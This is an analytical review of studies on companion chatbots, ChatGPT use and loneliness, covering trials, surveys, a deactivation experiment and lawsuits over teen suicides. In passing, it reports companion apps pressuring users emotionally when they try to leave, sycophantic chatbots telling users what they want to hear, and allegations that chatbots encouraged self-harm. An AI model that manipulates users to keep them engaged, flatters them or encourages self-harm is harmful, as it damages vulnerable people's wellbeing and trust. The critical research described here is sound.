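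In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, worked no better than keeping a journal. If the researchers split the students evenly, each group had about 100 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The trial may therefore have missed a small benefit from Sam. But the sample size less easily explains why texting a person helped and Sam didn't, because both groups had the same chance to show a benefit.

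In a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) raises two objections. The human pairs had met briefly face to face before they began texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both could have widened the gap. He also suggests that a human peer offers a way into a wider circle of friends, which has little to do with the texts. A student who texts a classmate for two weeks may end up having lunch with her. That is a real advantage of people over chatbots, but it means that the trial compared more than the conversations themselves.

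De Freitas's own experiments had more favorable results. In one, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The companion also reduced loneliness more than a journal or a task-based AI assistant did. De Freitas and his colleagues attribute the effect mainly to feeling heard.

The two sets of results could both be right if each chat comforts someone for an evening and the comfort then wears off. De Freitas's team measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, and found that the relief recurred through a week of daily use without building up. Li's team looked for change over two weeks. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot. Folk, her co-author, compared chatbots to "social junk food", which might feel good in the moment without nourishing people as relationships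 do.

A six-week study that De Freitas cites is harder to reconcile with the other trials. Students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without the app, and felt more connected to their university. One possible explanation is that a chatbot built for wellbeing encourages people to go out. Because the comparison group received no app, students with the chatbot may also have reported the improvements they thought the researchers expected.

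### Making a chatbot friendlier or more flattering

Researchers can also vary the chatbot's behaviour while keeping the rest of the experience the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama, an open model from Meta, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The versions are much like different doses of a drug, and participants can't easily undo the change by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

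The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomised whether they talked about emotional matters or UK policy. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the warmer versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The warmer versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

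Attachment, by contrast, grew. People using the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to one from addiction research, in which people come to want something more while liking it less. The comparison may be too strong, because most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They could have been sorry to lose it without depending on it.

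People liked moderately warm versions best and became most attached to them, while the warmest version put some people off. This matters for ordinary AI assistants because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already warmer than Llama's normal behaviour, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is the warmest version they tested.

To see whether regular use affected mental and social health, they ran a second trial in which 1,506 people from the same pool used the chatbot only once. Four weeks of use brought "no discernible benefit". With this many participants, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as small as about 0.1 SD, so this null result is far more informative than the one from Guingrich and Graziano. However, the comparison is between two trials, so it is fair only if the people in them were similar. The result is also an average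 over warm and cold chatbots, and over people discussing their feelings and people discussing policy, so it could hide effects in opposite directions.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by Ibrahim and colleagues, examines flattery instead of warmth, using chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. In five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, the researchers examined whether this changes how people feel about friends and family, who sometimes disagree with them. In the longitudinal study, the researchers randomly assigned people to get advice from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no AI.

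This design includes both comparisons that the MIT and OpenAI trial would have needed. Comparison with the group without AI shows a chatbot's overall effect, and comparison with the neutral group shows how much of that effect comes from flattery. The researchers concluded that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. This change in attitude could lead people to see less of their friends, but people can also find a relationship harder and still keep in touch as often as before.

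### Less lonely than what?

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant effect of voice, text or topic |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One week | Daily questionnaires only | Loneliness about 7 points lower |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
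| Li and colleagues | 296, two weeks | A journal, or a human peer | No better than the journal; only the peer reduced loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks; 1,506 for one session | A single session, or colder versions | No discernible benefit; about 6 points more sadness at parting with warmer versions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,075 across five studies | Neutral or challenging chatbots, or no AI | Other people seem more effortful and less satisfying |

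The trials estimated different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. De Freitas's experiments alone give three answers to whether chatbots reduce loneliness, depending on the comparison. Loneliness fell by about 17 points compared with how people felt before the week began. The reduction was about 7 points relative to people who only filled in questionnaires, and roughly zero relative to people who talked to a human stranger in another of the experiments. A company and a critic could therefore each cite an accurate result that supports their side.

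In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika did no more for loneliness than Wordle did, but that doesn't necessarily mean it did nothing. If a daily puzzle also eases loneliness a little, Replika could have helped and still shown no effect.

Which comparison matters depends on what the chatbot replaces. Suppose a first-year student is alone in her room one evening. If she would otherwise watch videos until she fell asleep, De Freitas's comparison with YouTube is the relevant one, and the chatbot probably improves her evening. If she would otherwise knock on a neighbour's door, Li's comparison is closer, and the chatbot may leave her with one fewer friend. We can't learn from these trials which case is more common, because the researchers chose the alternative to the chatbot.

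### People missing from the trials

Teenagers under 18 are almost entirely absent from these trials. Guingrich and Graziano recruited adults, as did Kirk and colleagues, and Li's team recruited university students. Yet in a 2025 Common Sense Media survey that De Freitas cites, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, and 13% used one daily. A 19-year-old who has just left home is a better substitute for these teenagers than a 45-year-old, but still not a good substitute.

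These trials also include few people at high risk. Guingrich and Graziano looked at whether more vulnerable participants reported a larger impact from Replika, and found no difference. But they compared only 31 vulnerable people with 47 others, so a difference had to be about 0.65 SD for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ethics boards are also unlikely to let researchers give a companion chatbot to someone who is suicidal and observe the effects. Kirk's team rightly monitored participants' welfare throughout, but this makes the trial safer than using an app alone at night.

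The chatbots in these trials also often put less pressure on users than commercial ones do. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Sam and the steered versions of Llama were research tools, and no one was using them to sell subscriptions.

A trial that assigns a chatbot to the general public will include few people who have already bonded with a companion over months or years. Among the 2,028 adults in Kirk's main trial, only 4%, or about 80 people, were using AI every day for company or emotional support when the trial began. Regular Replika users rate it as closer to them than anyone except a family member, according to De Freitas, while most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using it once their trial was over.

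## Surveys that follow companion chatbot users

Researchers can reach the committed users that the chatbot trials missed by surveying them, but this brings back confounding and reverse causation.

Diyi Yang's lab at Stanford University has run two such surveys of adults who use Character.AI. On that site, people chat with characters that they or other users have made, including fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners.

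### Opening up to a chatbot

The first study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 Americans once, and 237 of them also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages in all. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The well-being score was the average of answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

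People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But the 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason scored 0.48 lower than equally intensive users with other main reasons. That is about the same as the gap between single people and people with partners in the same analysis (0.47). The paper labels these figures as standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 suggests they are points on a seven-point scale. If so, 0.48 is roughly 0.36 standard deviations.

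The researchers also measured self-disclosure, meaning how willing people were to tell chatbots their personal thoughts and feelings. Among people who used chatbots for companionship, those one standard deviation higher in self-disclosure scored 0.30 lower on well-being, while among people who used chatbots for other reasons, they scored 0.08 higher.

Stanford University (2026) reported that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". A single survey can't show that opening up caused this, as the researchers acknowledge in the paper. In the donated chats where people disclosed most, 60.8% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. People who confide such things are likely to be unhappy already, so a survey would find a link between confiding and unhappiness even if confiding helped them.

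The disclosure result also depends on how the researchers identified companionship use. They tried three measures: people's main reason for using chatbots, the words they used to describe the relationship, and the content of their chats. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being on all three, but the association was significantly stronger among people who disclosed more only with the first measure, which identified about 133 companionship users.

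When the researchers adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives instead of intensity, the companionship gap shrank to 0.22. Like closeness to parents in the social media surveys, this number could be a confounder or, if chatbot use reduces it, a mediator.

The direction of the link between companion chatbot use and loneliness varies. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier.

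### The same questions a year later

The second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about 12 months later. Its first wave is so similar to the earlier study's sample in size, eligibility rules and make-up that many of the same people are probably in both, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first.

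Intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later engagement. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 SD. The claim that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being comes instead from a mediation analysis, which tries to split the link between a cause and an outcome into steps. The indirect link is the product of the steps:

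indirect link = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the link between engagement at the start and engagement a year later, and *b* is the link between later engagement and later well-being.

| Kind of engagement | *a* | *b* | Indirect link, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from people's own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, as stated purpose | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.01 (not significant) |
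| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

An indirect link of −0.03 SD is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. When the researchers excluded the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, the indirect link for intensity was larger, at −0.06 SD.

The *a* column shows only that heavy users tend to stay heavy users. Any sign of harm has to come from *b*, for which the researchers used engagement and well-being from the same survey. Adjusting for initial well-being doesn't account for people who became unhappy between the initial measurement and that survey. If a woman's closest friend moves away in month 10, and as a result she chats more and feels worse by month 12, the analysis counts her as evidence that chatting lowers well-being.

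The researchers then added time with other people as a further step. More intensive users at the second survey spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and those who spent more time with people had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives −0.02. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but it also fits the reverse, in which unhappy people stay at home and people who stay at home chat more. If −0.17 and 0.14 were simple correlations, a chain in either direction would produce the same correlation of −0.02 between chatting and well-being.

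The researchers asked about time with people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether heavy users had cut back or had always spent little time with others. The well-being measure also overlaps with time spent with people, because two of its six questions are about belonging to a community and having supportive people around.

To check the timing, Zhang and colleagues simulated engagement between the surveys by mixing each person's first and second answers and adding random noise. More engagement was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as they gave the first answers more weight. We would see this pattern if the link mostly reflected how people felt at the second survey, or if a chatbot's effects wore off quickly. Because the simulation was built from answers to the two surveys, it can't show what happened in the months between them.

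Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't return for the second survey, largely because many had stopped using Prolific, the site where they were recruited. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to come back. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this can't be read as a decline because the averages come from different groups of people.

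The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The correction can't remove bias from things they didn't measure. The panel would exaggerate the harm if heavy users who made new friends lost interest in surveys while those who became lonelier kept answering, and would understate it if people in crisis dropped out.

The link between intensity of use and happiness also changed sign between the two studies. Intensive users were happier in the first study, but in the panel, people whose chatbot use at the end was higher than their earlier use predicted were slightly less happy. Both results could be true if enthusiastic users are generally happier people but feel worse in a year when they chat more than usual. The intensity scale also includes pride in using chatbots, so cheerful people may score higher on it.

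### Does loneliness or the chatbot come first?

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial that compared a chatbot with a human peer, have better data on timing. Their 2026 study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Each survey covered the previous four months, so the researchers could compare chatbot use in one period with loneliness in the next.

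The study measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection. On both, loneliness predicted more social use of chatbots four months later. Chatbot use predicted more loneliness on the single question, but the link was not significant on the broader measure. The study therefore gives firmer support to the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots than to the idea that chatbots make them lonelier.

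Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a person's general sense of connection is more stable, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it. She may be right, but answers to a single question also tend to contain more random error, which can create a false path in a plain cross-lagged model. One significant result from two measures could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

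They also asked about events that could affect both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a move or a breakup. Breakups predicted less social connection later but not more chatbot use, so they are less likely to be a source of confounding. A list of events will still miss many things, such as a slow falling-out with a friend.

"Social use" included asking a chatbot for advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to take a job could count alongside someone who talked to a Replika partner every night. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use at each survey. The results are mostly about ordinary adults and may not apply to people with a long-standing chatbot companion.

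In a shorter study with three surveys, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers couldn't get a stable solution from a within-person model, so lasting differences between students may explain these links.

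### Replika users and their Reddit posts

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts instead of using questionnaires. They identified 3,451 users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each user's first post in a Replika forum. Software then flagged posts that sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal.

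The researchers compared these people with three other groups: Reddit users who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, those who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and general users. The ChatGPT group is especially useful because it helps separate having a companion from being interested in AI.

People who take up Replika may already differ from all three groups, so the researchers matched Replika users with similar non-users. From each person's earlier posts, they estimated a propensity score, the probability that the person would be a Replika user. The estimate took account of how often people posted, which words they used and how often they expressed distress. The researchers then compared people with similar scores, such as a Replika user with a score of 0.30 and non-users close to 0.30. They dropped anyone without enough suitable matches, which left 1,984 Replika users.

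After matching, the researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges. The share of posts that sounded lonely rose more among Replika users than in any comparison group, by 0.44 to 0.58, apparently in percentage points. The share that sounded suicidal rose by 0.61 to 1.39 more. Matching without difference-in-differences gives much more dramatic figures, with lonely posts 63% to 106% higher among Replika users.

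Matching balances only what researchers can measure. Suppose two men post equally cheerful messages about football and films for a year. Then one man's wife leaves him, and he downloads Replika that week. His posts become sadder while the other man's stay cheerful. Nothing in their earlier posts distinguishes them, so researchers would attribute his sadness to Replika. Difference-in-differences doesn't help, because his wife leaves just as he starts using the app.

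The matching also left differences between the groups on the things the researchers did measure. The largest was 0.23 SD, which is below the usual threshold of 0.25 but bigger than most of the effects in the social media dispute.

Joining a Replika forum also changes what people write about. Members discuss loneliness there, so someone could mention it more often without feeling lonelier. In February 2023, during the period when the researchers sampled Replika users, the company abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app, which distressed many users. Some of the despair in the posts may have come from losing a companion as they knew it rather than from having one.

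Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One no longer saw the need for friends, saying, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Another had used a chatbot character to rehearse a conversation with a friend. Chatbots do seem to displace friendships for some users, but we can't tell from 18 volunteers how common this is.

### Better questions, familiar weaknesses

These studies give good reason to think that lonely people seek out chatbots, and that Character.AI users who come for companionship are less happy than its other users. The evidence that using chatbots for companionship makes people lonelier is much weaker. The strongest such evidence is Folk and Dunn's result on emotional isolation, because they measured chatbot use before the loneliness it predicted. To find out whether chatbots displace human company, researchers need to randomly assign people to use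 them or go without.

The researchers avoided some mistakes of the early social media surveys. They asked why people used chatbots as well as how much, and Zhang and colleagues reported results for all three of their definitions of companionship.

These surveys also repeat other mistakes from social media research. Both Character.AI studies combine loneliness, life satisfaction and support into one score. Participants estimated their own daily chatting time, even though the site has exact records. All the Character.AI participants were adults.

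### 2.7% or 34%?

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. In one survey, 2.7% of 24,132 pupils in England reported using AI for mental health support. In another, 34% of 1,500 young adults in the United States did. Country alone can't explain the gap, since the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used chatbots this way in the past year.

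Age could account for part of the gap, because a survey of pupils may include children too young to have tried. But for age alone to reduce 25% to 2.7%, about nine in ten pupils would have to be too young.

The wording of survey questions can matter more. A girl who tells ChatGPT about an argument with her mother might say yes if asked whether she has talked to AI when upset, but no if asked whether she has used it for "mental health support". In the first Character.AI study, 11.8% of people chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

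A survey that asked about "companion apps" would also miss many people. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Asked to name their AI companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

Almost the whole gap could come from the questions covering different periods. Suppose 3% of teenagers use a chatbot for support in any given month. The share who have done so in the past year will be 3% if they are the same teenagers every month, but 31% if each month's users are a random 3% of all teenagers. Surveys from different years will also disagree because chatbots have spread so fast.

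These differences affect estimates of harm as well as headlines. Suppose the 2.7% are regular users who become 0.3 SD lonelier, and the rest of the 34% have tried a chatbot once or twice and are unaffected. A study that counts all 34% as users would find an average effect of about 0.02 SD. Researchers could better tell these groups apart by asking people how many days in the past month they used a chatbot and what they used it for.

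## Two weeks without ChatGPT

Most people who open an AI assistant want help with a task, not company. Surveys of Character.AI users can't show how that kind of use affects people's social lives, and trials that give people a chatbot cover only their first few weeks with it. So the Stanford lab behind the Character.AI surveys copied the Facebook experiments and paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Dora Zhao, who led the work, says in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that assistants were already common when the team began planning, and that a deactivation experiment suited their interest in sustained use.

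### The break

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Between May and July 2026, 625 of the 1,250 who qualified took part. About 85% said they used AI mostly for productivity. According to Dolan, only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection.

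The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days, for a bonus of $80. The other 319, the control group, went without for one day and earned $5.71. The researchers included this short break because they wanted both groups to have the same idea of what the study was about, as in the Facebook and Instagram study.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It did not check accounts with other companies' assistants, so the study would have detected someone using Gemini on a phone only if they reported it. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation through a research grant, but had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

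### What changed

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the long-break group than in the control group (*p* = 0.028). This *p*-value means the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is roughly 0.10 / 2.2, or 0.045. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives a reduction of 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The same arithmetic produces the other intervals in this table.

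| Long break compared with one day | Difference, in SDs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, end of the break | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Loneliness, two weeks later | −0.16 | −0.29 to −0.03 |
| Emotional state, two weeks later | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| Other psychological well-being, two weeks later | 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.19 |

If 100 people in every 1,000 start above some cut-off for severe loneliness, and scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.10 SD would leave about 84 above it. The interval runs from 71, which a health department would welcome, to 98.

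People on the long break also reported meeting more people face to face and spending more time socialising. Their working hours did not change significantly.

The figure is larger two weeks after the break, but the two intervals overlap almost completely, so this doesn't show that the benefit grew. Among 172 people in the long-break group who shared their ChatGPT records, use was still lower than before the experiment. The follow-up therefore partly measures a period of lighter use, and it doesn't show that the benefit outlasts a return to old habits.

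Emotional state and general well-being did not improve significantly, either during the break or afterwards. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* describes the improvement as concentrated in social outcomes, which is true of the significant results, but the estimates themselves are not so different. The follow-up interval for emotional state includes zero and 0.16, the estimate for loneliness. It also includes 0.06, the improvement from leaving Facebook in the 2020 election study, and 0.05, which *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a French study, calculated by pooling experiments on leaving Facebook. The experiment is too small to establish that a break from ChatGPT helps with loneliness but not mood.

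### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues suspect a form of displacement in which an assistant removes the small requests that gave people a reason to talk. This could happen even if nobody treats ChatGPT as a friend. For example, a man who wanted to cook his aunt's dumplings used to have to phone her, and they might have talked about dumplings for two minutes and the family for twenty. Now he can get a passable recipe without calling her.

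Some participants described this in their written answers, saying they asked relatives for recipes and brainstormed with colleagues during the break. Others mentioned fewer distractions or feeling more present in conversation, which is a different explanation. The Jerusalem Post reports that roughly 42% of the written answers described little or no change in social interaction.

An exploratory mediation analysis suggested that changes in socialising, and in satisfaction with it, may account for some of the drop in loneliness. This has the same weakness as the mediation analysis of Character.AI users. The researchers randomly assigned people to the long break, but not to socialise more during it, so people may have become more sociable because they felt less lonely for some other reason.

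A separate experiment gives better evidence for one step of the account. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 knowledge workers short descriptions of work tasks, some done with AI and some without, and asked them to rate how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. The workers rated themselves less likely to ask after AI-assisted work, especially when the task was brainstorming. They rated themselves more likely to ask when colleagues could see the AI being used in a shared workspace than when its use was private.

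These results measure what workers said they intended to do in imaginary situations. Each worker rated about ten descriptions, so many must have noticed that AI was one of the things that varied. Chow and colleagues also cite research with mixed results. Employees who often used AI at work were lonelier, but they also felt a greater need for company, which led them to help their colleagues more.

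People might also replace ChatGPT differently in the longer run. For two weeks, asking his aunt may be the easiest substitute. After a year, he might have gone back to a search engine, which many people used before 2022 instead of asking a relative. Being barred from ChatGPT for two weeks also gives someone something to talk about at lunch, but that novelty would wear off.

### Everyone else kept using it

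The participants stopped using ChatGPT, but most of their friends and colleagues didn't. This could matter because, in interviews for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), 13 of 17 students reported that asking other students for help now often involved generative AI, whether or not they used it themselves. One described the typical response to someone struggling as "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead."

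A student who gives up ChatGPT alone will keep getting that answer. If her whole class gave it up, she might get an explanation and some company, so an experiment on scattered individuals could understate what a group would gain by quitting together. Studies of Instagram have the same interference problem.

The experiment didn't survey the people participants turned to instead of ChatGPT, whose experience also matters. Li, who led the trial that compared a chatbot with a human peer, suggested to UBC that people feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it. If so, the aunt also benefits from the phone call, though a coworker who is interrupted repeatedly may not. Chow and colleagues note that using AI for routine questions could spare coworkers from overload.

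### Swapping apps, or swapping ChatGPT for people

People who left Facebook or Instagram in the 2020 election study spent most or all of the time they saved on other apps. Blocking 36 sites made it much harder for people to switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini in the same way. The ChatGPT estimate is therefore closer to the effect of going without AI assistants than the Instagram estimate was to the effect of going without social media.

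A break from Instagram frees up time, whereas a break from ChatGPT may take up time, because people still have to write the emails it would have helped with. If people did socialise more even though their chores took longer, being unable to ask ChatGPT for help would explain it better than having more free time.

Whether that condition holds depends on self-reports. In the Facebook experiments, Allcott and colleagues found a smaller shift to offline activities when they tracked phones in 2020 than participants had reported in 2018, though the pandemic may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues relied less on memory by sending eleven daily surveys that asked how many people participants had interacted with and for how long. But answering these questions repeatedly in a study about giving up AI makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers are interested in than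 it was in the election study, which had a long survey about politics.

The control group's one-day break only slightly reduces this demand effect, because by the final survey one group had gone two weeks without AI and the other had used it normally for most of that time. If the long break made one person in ten report 1 SD less loneliness than they felt, that alone would account for the whole result.

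### How little it would take to lose the result

The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times the 0.10 SD they found. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start made the experiment more sensitive than that; otherwise, 0.10 could not have been significant. But with a standard error of 0.045, an estimate must still be about 0.09 or more to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were 0.05, the experiment would have had about a one in five chance of a significant result, and any such result would have exaggerated the effect by at least three-quarters.

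Loneliness was also one of four primary outcomes, alongside emotional state, subjective well-being and whether people's basic psychological needs were met. The simplest correction for testing four outcomes multiplies the *p*-value by four, giving 0.11. That correction is overly strict when the outcomes are related, and loneliness is the outcome the displacement account most clearly predicts would change. Still, anyone who called the Instagram result "suggestive at best" because it failed a similar correction should be equally cautious about this one.

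Zhao and colleagues had registered a comparison of loneliness at the end of the break, adjusted for loneliness at the start, but their main analysis uses every wave of surveys and adds demographic information. They disclose the change, and a version of the planned analysis, weighted to account for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction. This is good evidence that switching methods did not produce the 0.10. It is less reassuring about statistical significance, because a standard error 12% larger would have pushed *p* above 0.05.

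Dropout is a bigger worry. In the long-break group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the controls, who had much less money at stake. In the election study, a gap of about two percentage points was enough to cast doubt on the Instagram result.

About 14% of the people who finished the long break have no counterpart among the controls. For those extra finishers to account for the entire effect, they would have to be about 0.74 SD less lonely than the rest of their group, after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. That is extreme, because nearly all of them would have to come from the people whose loneliness fell furthest. But a difference of only 0.09 SD would be enough for the confidence interval to include zero, and nobody could rule that out. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if the loneliest controls were the ones who stopped answering.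 The researchers assume in their statistical adjustments that dropout depends only on things they recorded.

Of those who finished, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the controls kept to their break. Lapses in the long-break group probably make the estimate slightly too small. If the people who lapsed got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.12 SD.

### Longer use, but not heavier use

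People who used ChatGPT more each day didn't detectably gain more from stopping, although we would expect them to if ChatGPT replaces requests to other people. Those who had been using it for longer did gain more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's effect on relationships may change as it becomes more embedded in daily life.

Neither finding is strong evidence. When researchers split a sample into halves and compare the effects, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, or about 0.09 SD here. The effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.25 SD for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Heavy users could easily benefit twice as much as light users without the difference being detected. Allcott and colleagues, with a far larger sample, also found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users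 of Facebook or Instagram.

The finding about length of use may be real, or it may be a chance result of how the sample was divided. The researchers also didn't assign people to start using ChatGPT in 2023 or 2026. Early adopters may have different jobs from later ones, or more colleagues to ask when they can't use it.

The low share of personal chats doesn't fully rule out companionship as an explanation either. According to Dolan, about four-fifths of the participants had used AI for social purposes at least once. If a woman asks ChatGPT forty spreadsheet questions a week and confides in it once, after a row with her sister, that one chat could still affect how lonely she feels more than the other forty.

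By early December 2026, the experiment had attracted press coverage, but no published replication or detailed rebuttal was easy to find. Even if the true effect is exactly 0.10 SD, an identical experiment would have only about a 60% chance of finding it significant, so a failed replication would be weak evidence that the original was wrong.

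## Suicide, delusions and other rare severe harms

None of the chatbot trials so far could have shown whether chatbots cause suicides. Worldwide, about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. At that rate, we would expect 0.016 suicides among the 2,028 adults who used a version of Llama for four weeks in the trial by Kirk's team. Researchers would have to run about 64 trials of that size and length to expect a single suicide.

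Average scores wouldn't reveal the harm either. If a chatbot worsened the mood of one user in 10,000 by 3 SD and had no effect on anyone else, average mood would worsen by 0.0003 SD. A chatbot could drive a few people to suicide even if it made the typical user slightly less lonely. It could also talk a few people out of suicide despite making the typical user lonelier.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 a year, a trial would need this many people in each group:

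*n* = 7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The researchers would have to follow all 470,000 people for a year, and would then compare about 24 events with about 47. So far, the evidence on severe harms comes instead from lawsuits, chat logs, psychiatric records and company statistics.

### What the lawsuits allege

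The 2024 suit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida ended without a trial. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle it and other families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

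Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that an unredacted version of the complaint alleges the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi tested the site after it had added safeguards and couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Days later, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and began looking for a buyer, Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A sale could affect who holds the chat logs that researchers would need.

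A San Francisco court is handling many of the suits against OpenAI together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge has let a separate case over a murder-suicide go ahead. OpenAI denies responsibility in the best-known case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. None of the ChatGPT cases appeared to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

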